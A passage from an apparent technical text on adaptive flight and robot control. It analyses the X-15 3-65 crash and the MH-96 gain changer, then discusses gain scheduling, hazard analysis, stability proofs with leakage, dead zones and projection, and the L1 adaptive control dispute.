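The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, converted to seconds after launch.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the aircraft's electrical system, until second 226 |
| 81 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 93–113 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre exceeds its intended bank angles; the nose begins a slow drift to the right |
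| 141 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
| 164 | Ground control calls the peak altitude, about 261,000 feet |
| 178 | Adams switches to manual control of the reaction jets |
| 234 | "I'm in a spin" |
| 263 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45° dive |
| 270 | The control surfaces enter a limit cycle at their maximum rate, 26° per second |
| 287 | Break-up begins |

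Thompson and Welsh published a recording of the pitch gain from this flight, which shows two opposite failures. In the first, electrical noise held the gain down for most of the climb and the coast over the peak. This would have had little effect lower in the atmosphere, where even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. But at high altitude the aircraft steered with small rocket jets, and the MH-96 switched the automatic jets on when the average gain passed 90% of maximum and off when it fell below 60%. The designers had used high gain as a sign of thin air, but the noise kept the gain low even in thin air, so the automatic jets were off for nearly all of the coast.

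Adams had no indicator showing this. By bad luck, the jets came back on just before each planned manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded. After he took over the jets by hand, he apparently misread a two-mode attitude display, and he turned the aircraft further off course until it was flying sideways. The automatic jets would have resisted that turn.

The second failure happened during the spin. Large commands and fast rotation masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, and all the gains rose to maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air, where its pitch gain was far too high. The tail surfaces began to swing up and down through 20° in a sawtooth pattern. At 26° per second, each full cycle takes about 1.5 seconds, so there was time for about eleven cycles before the break-up. The oscillation used all the speed at which the surfaces could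 move, leaving Adams without effective control in pitch or roll.

### Two reconstructions

Dydek and colleagues built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96 and looked for a fault that would reproduce the accident. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and entered a spinning dive, while the adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. They concluded that the fault had changed the aircraft so much that none of the gains the MH-96 could choose was adequate.

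The match shows that such a fault could lead to a similar crash, but there is little evidence that the fault occurred. Dydek and colleagues wrote that flight-recorded data from the crash were not available, and took the order of events from a history based on the radio transcript. But Thompson and Welsh published traces of altitude, attitude, tail position and gain in 1970. They describe the left and right tail surfaces moving symmetrically in the final oscillation, which is hard to reconcile with the right surface having lost 80% of its effect, unless the fault had cleared by then.

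The model also left out the reaction jets, which the aircraft needed at the altitude where it lost control. Its listed controls are the engine, the tail surfaces and the rudder. It limited how far the surfaces could move but not how fast, so it could not reproduce an oscillation at 26° per second. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues attribute the missing recovery to the pilot's recovery technique, which their controller did not include.

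They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the same fault, and claimed that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it. Simulating one fault on one trajectory is not enough to support that claim. The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion, allowed for actuator saturation and had a well-designed fixed controller underneath, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adaptation law. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) were more cautious in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, presenting the work as "how and what if" scenarios for what might have led to the crash.

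The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, the agency's internal review body, had better evidence. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) combined reconstructed flight data with analysis and simulation of the MH-96, and examined the electrical power and instruments. The centre's team traced the start of the accident to the arcing motor, which nobody had tested for high altitude. Barshi and colleagues add that Adams could very likely have recovered the flight if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. Instead, controllers kept telling him that he was looking good.

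On this account, adaptation contributed to the accident but did not start it. Barshi and colleagues' list of contributing factors includes the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and a gain-control design that let a system failure interfere with the pilot's control. They attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the limit cycle, and judge that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96, as he was supposed to, when he switched to manual control.

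Orr, the technical lead of that review, also works on flight control for NASA's Moon rocket, whose adaptive autopilot borrows ideas from the MH-96, so he had a professional interest in its findings on adaptation. Dydek and colleagues had an interest too, because they were presenting a replacement controller. But the NASA account is better supported, because it fits the recorded gains and surface movements and, unlike the 80% fault, explains why the jets were off.

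It also agrees with Thompson and Welsh, who in 1970 blamed a combination of causes. They wrote that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this particular loss of control, but that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. They seem right. The gain changer raised the gain to its maximum in thin air and failed to lower it during the dive through dense air. A fixed controller with the same gain, filters and actuators could have oscillated in the same way, but no engineer would have chosen that gain for the dive.

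### Describing functions

Why the surfaces oscillated is a separate question from how the gain got so high. According to NASA's account of the review, the team studied the oscillation with *describing-function analysis*, an early twentieth-century method for predicting when a nonlinear loop will sustain an oscillation. Orr thought that designers who relied only on simulation "may not have found this case".

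The method assumes that the loop is already oscillating as a sine wave. Each nonlinear part can then be described by two numbers, how much it shrinks the wave and how much it delays it, and both depend on the wave's size. If a wave of some size and frequency returns unchanged after one trip around the loop, the loop can have a limit cycle at that size and frequency.

For an actuator whose speed cannot exceed R, a large enough sine-wave command of amplitude A and frequency ω produces a triangular wave. Its main component has size and lag

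$$N = \frac{4R}{\pi\omega A}, \qquad \varphi = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\pi R}{2\omega A}\right)$$

where N is the ratio of output to input. At 26° per second and one cycle every 1.5 seconds, the actuator follows a command of ±6° faithfully. A command of ±20° produces a triangle of only about ±10°, and it arrives 60° late. Bigger commands arrive later still, so a loop can be stable for small motions and unstable for large ones.

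The carriage on the belt shows how a simulation can miss this. Suppose its gain is frozen at 14, below the stable limit of 15.7 set by its 0.1-second delay, and the motor can change its speed by at most 5 m/s every second. A wave returns in step only if the lags of the carriage, delay and motor add up to 180°. At 8.6 radians per second, the carriage contributes 90° and the delay 49°, so the motor must contribute the remaining 41°. The formulas give that lag when the carriage swings about 8.6 cm either side of its resting point.

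Swings below a certain threshold die away, while larger ones grow until something else stops them, such as the motor's top speed. An engineer who simulated only bumps of 1 or 2 cm would see the carriage settle every time, however many simulations they ran. The describing function gives the threshold in a few lines of calculation, but only approximately, because it treats the wave as a sine. This loop is simple enough to calculate the threshold exactly, and it is 7.7 cm. It makes sense to use the approximation to find the dangerous region and then simulate there.

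### Freezing the gains and flying it again

In that example, the carriage ran away even with adaptation switched off, because the gain was already too high. An investigator who froze the software at its last value and saw the same failure might wrongly conclude that adaptation was not the cause. The result of such a test therefore depends on the value at which the software is frozen.

The test requires a record of every adaptive parameter throughout the flight, along with the commands, sensor readings and actuator positions. This was possible even in the 1960s, since the X-15's instruments recorded the output of its gain computers. For a controller like the walking network of Liu and colleagues, the record would also need to include the network's memory.

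The investigator first replays the flight in simulation with adaptation running and checks that the simulated gains follow the recorded ones. If they don't, the model is missing something and provides little evidence about the cause. The investigator then repeats the replay with the same disturbance but with the parameters frozen at their values from before the trouble began. If the failure disappears, adaptation was necessary for it. A third replay, with the parameters frozen at the values reached just before the failure, shows whether the loop was unstable at those settings or whether the parameters had to keep changing for the failure to occur.

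On the X-15, the second replay should start as the aircraft leaves the spin and be run twice, once with the maximum gain and once with a gain suited to the denser air. Thompson and Welsh's account of the simulations after the accident suggests that the system or the pilot could have recovered the aircraft by reducing the gain. The earlier loss of heading needs its own replay, in which the investigator must treat the jets separately. The MH-96 switched the jets according to the gain, so freezing the gain at a high value would also turn them on, and the result would mix the effects of better damping and working jets.

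A replay is also limited because Adams's recorded stick movements were responses to what the aircraft actually did, and he would have moved the stick differently if it had behaved differently. The replay is most trustworthy in the first seconds after it departs from the recorded flight, so restarting it from several points is better than running it once from launch to impact.

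## Choosing what the software may adapt, and how far

The distinct advantage that Thompson and Welsh asked for is most likely when a machine's response to commands changes a lot while it runs. A fixed controller on such a machine has predictable parameters, but the machine's behaviour may vary so much that knowing them is little help.

### A plant that varies 20-fold

Take the carriage on its belt again, and suppose that the motor's effect on its speed varies:

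$$\dot{x} = b\,u + d, \qquad u = -k\,x$$

Here b can vary from 1 to 20, much as the force from an aircraft's control surfaces varies with air density. An error now shrinks at the rate kb, the loop's total gain. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable at a total gain of 15.7 per second, so the designer limits the total gain to 5 per second, which leaves a threefold margin.

A fixed k must meet that limit at b = 20, so it can be at most 0.25. With k = 0.25, an error shrinks by 63% in 0.2 seconds at b = 20, but takes 4 seconds to shrink that much at b = 1. A steady disturbance d leaves an error of d/(kb), so a disturbance of up to 1 m/s can push the carriage 20 cm off target at b = 20 and 4 m at b = 1. These figures ignore the delay's effect on the response. An engineer who doesn't know b has to keep 4 m clear, even though every number in the software is a known constant.

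If the software instead keeps k equal to 5/b, the total gain is always 5, so the response always takes 0.2 seconds and the carriage stays within 20 cm. The adapting carriage is therefore more predictable than the non-adapting one, because it stays within a set of states one-twentieth the size.

All this assumes that the software adapts correctly. If it works from an estimate of b, the total gain is 5 times the true b divided by the estimate. An estimate 20 times too high makes the carriage as slow as the fixed controller at its worst. An estimate below about a third of the true value makes the loop unstable. The second kind of error occurred in the X-15's final dive, when the MH-96 kept a gain suited to thin air.

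### The case for leaving the parameters alone

Another alternative, besides a fixed controller, is to divide the range of b into bands, each covering one doubling, and give each band a gain that suits its upper end. Five gains cover the whole range.

| b | Response time, one fixed gain | Five scheduled gains | Correctly adapted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 1.3 s | 0.27 s | 0.2 s |
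| 10 | 0.4 s | 0.32 s | 0.2 s |
| 20 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |

So five numbers, all of which an engineer can analyse beforehand, give most of the benefit. Lavretsky (2026), in *Control of Flight*, describes how aircraft designers do this at Boeing's scale. They cover the flight envelope with a dense set of conditions, write a simplified linear model around each, design a controller for each model and interpolate between the controllers.

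Scheduling also keeps the judgement about risk with people. Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), by the safety engineer Mario Trapp, gives the example of a safeguard that keeps an automated car at a safe distance. It should use different braking figures for dry roads, heavy rain and snow. Engineers can define these variants and decide when to switch between them during development, so that, in Trapp's words, "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow".

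A schedule still needs a measurement that reveals b, and an ordinary drone has no sensor for the weight of a parcel just strapped to it. The case for adaptation is strongest when a change is large and no sensor measures it.

### Recent results on robots and drones

In *L1-MPPI*, Kotek, Procházka and colleagues (2026) flew a drone around a figure of eight at up to 13.5 m/s. One part of the controller planned commands from a fixed model. An adaptive part compared the predicted and measured motion 100 times a second, treated the difference as an unknown disturbance, filtered it and added a correction to the command. To create a mismatch, they set the drone's mass in the controller to 0.8 kg instead of its actual 1.43 kg.

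In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) made a 31.5-gram drone hover with and without a payload. A network with frozen weights estimated the disturbing forces and turning moments from its last 64 observations, and a trained control policy used the estimate. The table gives root-mean-square position errors from the real flights.

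| Flight | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Kotek and colleagues, nothing changed | 0.654 m | 0.703 m |
| Kotek and colleagues, wrong mass figure | 1.266 m | 0.727 m |
| Saj and colleagues, no payload | 0.074 m | 0.024 m |
| Saj and colleagues, 25% extra mass | 0.160 m | 0.030 m |

The first two rows fit the 20-fold argument well. The wrong mass figure nearly doubled the fixed controller's error but raised the adaptive one's by only 3%. When nothing had changed, adaptation increased the error by 7%. This may be due to chance, because Kotek and colleagues give no spread for the real flights and found no significant increase in simulation.

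The comparison by Saj and colleagues overstates the benefit of adaptation, because their adaptive controller also kept a running total of altitude error and used a calibration from real flights, while the fixed one did neither. A fixed controller with a running total, like the cruise control, would probably have removed much of the sag under load. They also trained a fixed policy against random forces to make it robust, but it oscillated so badly without any payload that they stopped testing it. That result is stronger evidence about their training method than about robust control in general.

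Unlike the previous two experiments, the one in *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (Preiss, Xie and colleagues, 2025) changed the gains directly. The software adjusted ten gains on a 39-gram drone 500 times a second, using a model to work out which way to move each gain to reduce a penalty based mostly on position error. The drone followed its intended path more closely than it did with gains that an expert had tuned over several days, both in gusts from three household fans and with a weight that added 60% to its mass. The flights are good evidence that the method improves tracking but weak evidence that it is safe, because the researchers put no limits on the gains and their theoretical guarantee depends on a stability condition that they call hard to verify and did not prove for this drone.

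Adaptation can keep a legged robot from falling. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot without adaptation typically fell soon after the experimenters added 5 kg or restricted one leg's joints. With adaptation it walked further, though it sometimes failed in the extreme settings. *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) reports simulations in which objects landed on a walking robot at random times. The robot carried up to 79% of its own mass with adaptation and up to 41% without.

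Some changes can wait until the machine has stopped, so an engineer can test them before the machine uses them. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a legged robot whose original policy failed every trial with a 15 kg payload and every trial on an oiled surface. After retraining on about 30 minutes of real data for each task, the robot succeeded in four of five payload trials and all five on oil.

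An adaptive controller may also do better because it has better information. *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) describes a drone that hovered while its arm moved. Its error was 3.17 cm with the new controller and 15.55 cm with a standard fixed one. The new controller learned from recent motion, but it also read the arm's joint positions, which a schedule could have used too. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) say that drone controllers are hard to compare because researchers test them on such different tasks and simulators. Their paper, *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, offers a common simulation testbed.

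### What may change, how far, how fast and on what evidence

A designer can start by listing everything about the plant that varies, and how much and how fast it varies. Failure records can help with this list. NASA, for example, used launch-failure statistics to justify the adaptive autopilot on its Moon rocket. The designer then checks whether a fixed or scheduled design can handle each item. Only the items it can't handle are candidates for adaptation.

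Adapting the wrong parameter can be worse than adapting none. When Kotek and colleagues doubled the drag in simulation, a controller that could adjust only its mass estimate had an error of 1.622 m on the figure-eight path, compared with 1.172 m for the same controller without adaptation. Even adapting the parameter that changed may not be worthwhile. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a legged robot pushing objects tracked its speed better when it adapted to a change in an object's mass. When the floor's friction changed, adapting gave the robot a much more accurate friction value than a fixed setting, but did not clearly improve its speed tracking. A designer with that result should leave friction fixed, because every adaptive parameter adds to the verification work.

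The kind of parameter matters too. Kotek and colleagues add a correction to the command and leave the gains unchanged, so the correction resembles the cruise controller's running total and is easier to analyse than a changing gain. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees available for each family of learning methods. Learning the coefficients of a linear model can support proofs that the system is stable and stays within its constraints, but reinforcement learning without a model has no guarantee of its own.

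A schedule can narrow the range over which the software must adapt. In the carriage example, if the schedule finds b to within a factor of two, the software need only adapt k between the scheduled gain and twice that gain. If k then stays at the worst value in that range, the total gain is 10, which exceeds the design limit but is still stable. With no schedule, the software needs the full 20-fold range, and the worst value of k produces a total gain of 100. Lavretsky describes a similar division of labour, in which an adaptive addition preserves the behaviour of a baseline controller when the aircraft differs from its model or a control fails. Enforcing the chosen range requires separate methods.

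The right speed of adaptation depends on the plant. If b can double in 10 seconds and the software's estimate is 10 seconds old, the total gain reaches 10, so the estimate should be less than 10 seconds old. Adaptation should also be much slower than the loop's own 0.2-second response, so that the software does not treat a passing swing as a change in the plant. If b more than triples in an instant, the loop becomes unstable before the software has any data about the change, however fast it adapts, and the fixed part of the design has to survive until that data arrives. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) reports that a drone with 35% extra mass took about 7 seconds to reach its intended height of 1 m, and someone has to decide whether flying too low for that long is acceptable.

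Finally, the designer states what evidence justifies a change. *An adaptive hierarchical control framework for quadrupedal robots in planetary exploration* (Stark, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) estimates a robot's mass and the horizontal position of its centre of mass from the forces at its feet. Those forces don't reveal the height of the centre of mass in the robot's normal stance, so the framework holds that height constant. Software should likewise hold an estimate constant while the data are temporarily inadequate, such as when the carriage's motor is saturated or the carriage moves too little to reveal b.

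### The safety argument for each kind of adaptation

Diemert and Weber, whose water heater appeared earlier, define a *safety-critical self-adaptive system* by three conditions. It handles change and uncertainty with little or no human help. It has a managed part that does the work and a managing part that changes the managed part. A wrong action by the managed part could contribute to a hazard or fail to reduce the hazard's effects. Whether a particular adaptation affects safety is a separate question, so the designer has to classify each one. Diemert and Weber define their classes in terms of the *safety case*, the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe.

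| Class | What the software may change | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | Only things that do not affect safety functions | The adaptation cannot interfere with those functions |
| Type I | Settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all intended conditions | The software uses only these settings, and changing between them is safe |
| Type II | Settings that are safe under stated conditions | As for Type I, and the conditions hold or the system handles violations |
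| Type III | Settings that nobody could check beforehand | The run-time checks are suitable, the software rejects settings that fail them, and it responds to warning signs |

The three versions of the heater described earlier are Types I to III. The same adaptations could be Type 0 if a separate monitor that they cannot affect shuts the outlet valve and cuts the power within two seconds of the water passing 90 °C. The carriage's limited range is Type II because it is safe only while the schedule has the right band.

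### Looking for hazards in one decision

A control system can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, therefore looks for *unsafe control actions* as well as the broken parts from which many traditional hazard analyses start. An action can be unsafe because the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or late, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. For example, the switching logic for the X-15's automatic jets worked as designed but left them off when the aircraft needed them.

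*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) applies the method to the managing software as well as the machine. The analysis for the water heater follows.

1. Name the loss and the hazard. Someone could be scalded, and the hazard is water that is too hot.
2. Draw the control loops. The managing software has a monitor that records the inflow, an analyser that judges the conditions, a planner that picks the gains and an executor that installs them.
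3. Classify the adaptation. It is Type II, because each set of gains is safe only for certain inflows.
4. Look for unsafe control actions. One that Diemert and Weber found is that the monitor updates the inflow data late, so the software picks the next gains for conditions that no longer hold.
5. Work out how this could cause harm. Suppose the record shows fast inflow below 2 °C, but the water has since warmed. The software installs the aggressive gains meant for cold water, and the outflow overheats.

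A search for broken parts could miss a failure caused by old data, because the sensor may be accurate and the gains may be correct for the conditions it recorded. One remedy is to timestamp every measurement, block aggressive gains based on old data, and return to the cautious setting if updates stop.

Diemert and Weber found eight unsafe control actions for this small heater and wrote 15 mitigations. For an underwater vehicle they found 45 unsafe control actions. They did not test whether other analysts would find the same ones, or whether their version finds more than ordinary STPA. The method also does not set a maximum age for the inflow data. The designer has to calculate that limit from how fast the inflow can warm, in a calculation like the one for the carriage's ageing estimate of b.

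## Setting limits on the adapting parameters

An adapting parameter can drift out of the range chosen for it. On the carriage's belt, a steady disturbance kept raising the gain until it reached about 15.7, where the 0.1-second delay made the loop unstable. Control theorists have since proposed several changes to adaptation laws to prevent this kind of drift. Each requires the designer to know something about the machine, such as the size of the disturbance or the length of the delay.

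### Leakage and dead zones

*Leakage*, also known as σ-modification, adds a term that pulls the parameter back towards zero. The carriage's law becomes

$$\dot{k} = \gamma\,(x^2 - \sigma k)$$

The carriage still settles about 1/k metres from its target, so with γ = 1 and σ = 0.001 the two terms balance when k³ = 1,000. The gain therefore stops at 10, well short of the limit. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) explain in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* that such changes remove the adaptation loop's integral action, the running total that let the gain climb forever.

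If the belt speeds up to 3 m/s, the terms balance at k³ = 9,000, or a gain of about 20.8. The gain passes 15.7 about two and a half minutes later, and the loop becomes unstable. A larger σ would keep the loop stable at this speed, but a fast enough belt would still make it unstable, so leakage works only if the designer knows how large the disturbance can get.

Leakage prevents drift, but it can also cause a burst of its own by erasing a setting that the machine needs. If the carriage has no belt and tends to run away from its target by itself, with ẋ = x + u, it needs a gain above 1. While it sits still at the target, leakage slowly lowers the gain below 1. If sensor noise has left it 1 mm off target at that moment, the error grows to roughly 10 cm before the law raises the gain enough to bring it back.

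One variant, e-modification, makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so the leak fades when the machine is tracking well. On the original belt, the law k̇ = x² − σ|x|k with σ = 0.01 also settles at a gain of 10. When the belt speed triples, the gain moves toward 17.3, which is better than 20.8 but still unstable.

A *dead zone* stops adaptation whenever the error is small. If the carriage stops adapting within 10 cm of the target, the gain again stops at 10. But at 3 m/s the error jumps to 30 cm and adaptation restarts. The error would not fall back to 10 cm until the gain reached 30, and the loop goes unstable before that, in under two minutes. The designer has to make the dead zone wider than the error that the largest disturbance causes at an acceptable gain, and accept an error of that size.

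### A hard limit

The simplest remedy is to cap the gain. If the software never lets the gain exceed 10, the loop stays stable at any belt speed, because its stability depends on the gain and the delay but not on the disturbance.

| Change to the law | Gain at 1 m/s | Gain at 3 m/s | Result at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, σ = 0.001 | 10 | 20.8 | Unstable |
| e-modification, σ = 0.01 | 10 | 17.3 | Unstable |
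| Dead zone of 10 cm | 10 | 30 | Unstable |
| Cap at 10 | 10 | 10 | Stable, 30 cm from target |

The unstable entries are the gains at which each law would settle if the loop could stay stable that long.

With the cap, the carriage sits 30 cm from its target instead of 10, but a designer can calculate that distance beforehand and keep the space clear. The cap also depends on knowledge of the plant. If the delay grows from 0.1 to 0.16 seconds, or the motor's effect increases by 60%, even a gain of 10 is unstable.

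With several parameters, the usual cap is *projection*. The designer chooses a region of permitted values, and the software removes any part of an update that would take the parameters outside it. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2011) uses a ball with a thin outer layer. Inside the ball, the parameters move freely. In the layer, the software scales down the outward part of each update, and at the outer surface it removes that part. The parameters can still move along the surface or back inwards, so the software can keep adapting at the limit.

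The limits are hard to choose. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues warn that very wide limits can leave the loop unstable, while very narrow ones can make it perform poorly. They propose finding the limits by trial instead. A supervising algorithm checks whether the machine's signals have shrunk enough after each period with a given pair of gains, and disqualifies the pair if they have not. When they simulated the Rohrs counterexample with the disturbance that had made its gains drift, the algorithm settled on a stable pair after two switches. However, it can disqualify a pair only after the machine has responded badly to it, and Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting swings may be unacceptable in practice. Where the plant's delay and strength are known, it is better to calculate the range from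 them.

### Limiting the speed of adaptation

*Normalisation* divides each update by a measure of how large the signals are. The carriage's law might become

$$\dot{k} = \frac{\gamma x^2}{1+x^2}$$

so that with γ = 1 the gain can never rise by more than 1 per second. This helps most when the error is large. In the earlier example of a saturated motor, the gain rises to about 11 during the ten-second surge instead of 23, and to about 13 by the time the carriage is back at its target, which is still stable. A 20-second surge would push it past the limit anyway. Normalisation does almost nothing about slow drift, because at an error of 10 cm it reduces the update by only 1%.

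Slowing adaptation by reducing γ has a similar weakness. It gives the loop time to respond between changes, but it only postpones the failure if the signals do not meet the criterion of Kokotovic and colleagues.

These methods therefore work best when combined with a range limit. The range limit bounds the parameter's values, and a limit on how fast the parameter can change keeps a brief disturbance from pushing it quickly to the end of that range.

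### What a stability proof needs

A short proof shows what each remedy repairs. The version here simplifies one by Hovakimyan and colleagues. The plant is

$$\dot{x} = -a x + \theta x + u$$

where a is a known positive number and θ is an unknown constant. The controller cancels the unknown term with an estimate, u = −θ̂x + r, where r is the command. The goal is to match a reference model, ẋₘ = −axₘ + r, which starts in the same state as the plant. Write e for xₘ − x and θ̃ for the error in the estimate, θ̂ − θ.

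1. Subtracting the plant from the reference model gives ė = −ae + θ̃x. The unknown now appears only as a parameter error multiplied by a measured signal.
2. Choose an energy-like quantity that includes both errors, V = ½(e² + θ̃²/Γ), where Γ sets the speed of adaptation.
3. As the system moves, V changes at the rate −ae² + θ̃xe + θ̃(dθ̂/dt)/Γ.
4. Set the adaptation law to dθ̂/dt = −Γxe. The last two terms cancel, leaving −ae².
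5. V can therefore never rise. Neither error can exceed what the starting value of V allows, and |e| never exceeds the initial parameter error divided by √Γ.
6. A further result, Barbalat's lemma, shows that e tends to zero if the command is bounded. It does not show that θ̂ tends to θ.

If a disturbance of size at most W acts on the plant, the rate of change of V is at most −ae² + W|e|, so V can rise whenever |e| is below W/a. The tracking error is small at those times, so V can keep rising only if the parameter error grows. This growth is how parameter drift appears in the proof. Leakage adds a term to the rate of change of V that is negative whenever the parameter error is larger than θ. A dead zone stops the parameter updates while |e| is below W/a. Both methods require a bound W on the disturbance.

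Unmodelled dynamics cause a more serious failure at the same step of the proof. Their effect depends on the machine's motion and on the command, which contains θ̂x, so we cannot assume it stays within a fixed bound W. The extra term can grow as fast as ae² or faster, so V is not guaranteed to fall even when the errors are large.

The first step is invalid when the actuator saturates, because the subtraction assumed that the plant received all of u. The difference between u and what the actuator delivers enters the error equation as another disturbance, which grows with the command. The designer can keep this disturbance out of the adaptation law with the correction described earlier.

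Projection reverses the order of the argument. It bounds the parameter first, without any reference to the tracking error. Let D be the width of the permitted range, and suppose that the true θ lies inside it. Then |θ̃| can never exceed D, so V can become large only if e is large, and when |e| is above W/a, V falls. A system that starts with no tracking error therefore satisfies

$$|e| \le \sqrt{\left(\frac{W}{a}\right)^2 + \frac{D^2}{\Gamma}}$$

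With W = 0.1, a = 1, D = 2 and Γ = 100, the error stays below about 0.22. If θ lies outside the range, the step fails because projection may block the update that would have reduced V.

### Projection with unmodelled dynamics

Matsutani and colleagues extended this argument to machines with unmodelled dynamics. Earlier proofs required the machine to start close enough to its target, but theirs holds from any starting state. They credit projection, which keeps the adapting parameter within a known bound and so lets them treat the rest as a linear system whose coefficients vary within limits.

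The result covers linear plants whose states a sensor can measure, with ideal parameters inside the permitted region. It also needs the neglected dynamics to be weak enough:

$$4\,\beta_m\,\beta_\eta\,\theta_{\max}\,\lambda_{\max} < 1$$

Here β_η is the strength with which commands drive the neglected dynamics, divided by twice the rate at which those dynamics die away. β_m is a similar ratio for the designer's model, θ_max is the largest feedback gain that projection permits, and λ_max is the actuator's largest possible effect. Halving the permitted gain doubles the neglected dynamics that the proof can tolerate, so widening the range as a precaution weakens the guarantee.

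The result is much weaker for time delays. Matsutani and colleagues replaced the delay with an approximation that fits their equations, and found that the condition then essentially requires the plant to be stable without control. The carriage on its belt does not return to its target by itself, so this proof does not cover it, although the direct calculation for its cap does. Later work by Hussain and colleagues in the same line of research covers the Rohrs plant.

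Aircraft engineers also usually require more than boundedness. They certify fixed controllers by their margins for extra gain and lag. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) notes that the standard margins apply to an adaptive controller only once its parameters have settled, but large disturbances are more likely while the parameters are still changing. He calculated equivalent margins numerically for that period. Margins calculated this way are useful, but they apply only to the simulated model and manoeuvres, not to every case that a proof would cover.

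### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

*L1 adaptive control* was meant to provide both margins and fast adaptation. It is named after the L1 norm, a measure of the largest output a system can produce from an input of a given size. The drone controller of Kotek and colleagues used this method. A predictor runs alongside the machine, and the software uses the prediction error to rapidly update its estimate of the disturbance. A low-pass filter between the estimate and the actuators removes fast signals.

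Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that the filter separates the speed of adaptation from robustness. They compare two controllers on a simple plant with an unknown disturbance. In the conventional one, faster adaptation raises the gain of the whole loop. The longest delay it can tolerate, calculated from their equations, is about 100 milliseconds at Γ = 10, 10 milliseconds at Γ = 100 and 1 millisecond at Γ = 1,000. With an L1 filter that passes signals up to 1 radian per second, the tolerance approaches 1.6 seconds as adaptation gets faster.

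Designers who use the filter still have to trade performance against robustness. The same equations show that, with very fast adaptation, this loop stays stable until its gain doubles. If the designer widens the same simple filter to 10 radians per second to correct faster disturbances, a 10% rise in gain is enough to destabilise the loop. Hovakimyan and colleagues acknowledge that robustness limits the filter's width, and say they aim to cancel only the slow part of the uncertainty.

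Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-“Adaptive” Control*, made a more basic objection. The proof plant from above is enough to show it, with r = 0. The filtered command obeys

$$\dot{u} = -k\,(u + \hat{\theta}x)$$

where k is now the width of the filter. The plant's own equation says that u + θx equals ẋ + ax. Substituting this gives

$$\dot{u} = -k\,(\dot{x} + a x) - k\,\tilde{\theta}x$$

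Without its last term, this is an ordinary controller with two fixed gains, k on the error and ka on the running total of the error, like the cruise control. Neither gain contains the unknown θ. Ortega and Panteley proved that the last term tends to zero if the system stays bounded. They also proved that if the fixed controller fails to stabilise the plant, the L1 controller fails too. In this example the fixed controller works for every θ below k + a, so a designer who knows the largest possible θ can choose a large enough k and leave out the adaptation.

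They also criticised the bound on the prediction error. This bound shrinks as adaptation speeds up, but it holds only if the predictor starts in exactly the same state as the machine, and no sensor is accurate enough to ensure that. *L1-Adaptive Control* adds that very fast adaptation can cause numerical instability, and that inserting the filter worsens the guaranteed bounds on performance and robustness. The objection about the filter is weaker than the proof that the controller converges to a fixed one, because a worse bound does not always mean worse behaviour.

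The supporters had already conceded part of the case. In a 2011 abstract that Ortega and Panteley quote, Naira Hovakimyan and three co-authors wrote that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". In *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, a reply on her website, Hovakimyan writes that the L1 version differs from an ordinary controller with a running total because it totals the prediction error and filters the result, which lets it total very quickly and cancel rapid disturbances. She also argues that the method applies to a broader class of nonlinear systems than several fixed linear designs do. The critics' proof covers only linear plants, so it does not refute that claim.

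The flight tests were successful. In *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*, Gregory, Xargay and colleagues made a remotely piloted jet, a 5.5% scale model of an airliner, progressively less stable while a pilot practised a difficult landing. The handling ratings run from 1 (best) to 10 (loss of control).

| Aircraft | Stick moves the surfaces directly | With L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 3 |
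| Stability removed | 10 | 5 |
| Actively unstable | Not reported | 7 |

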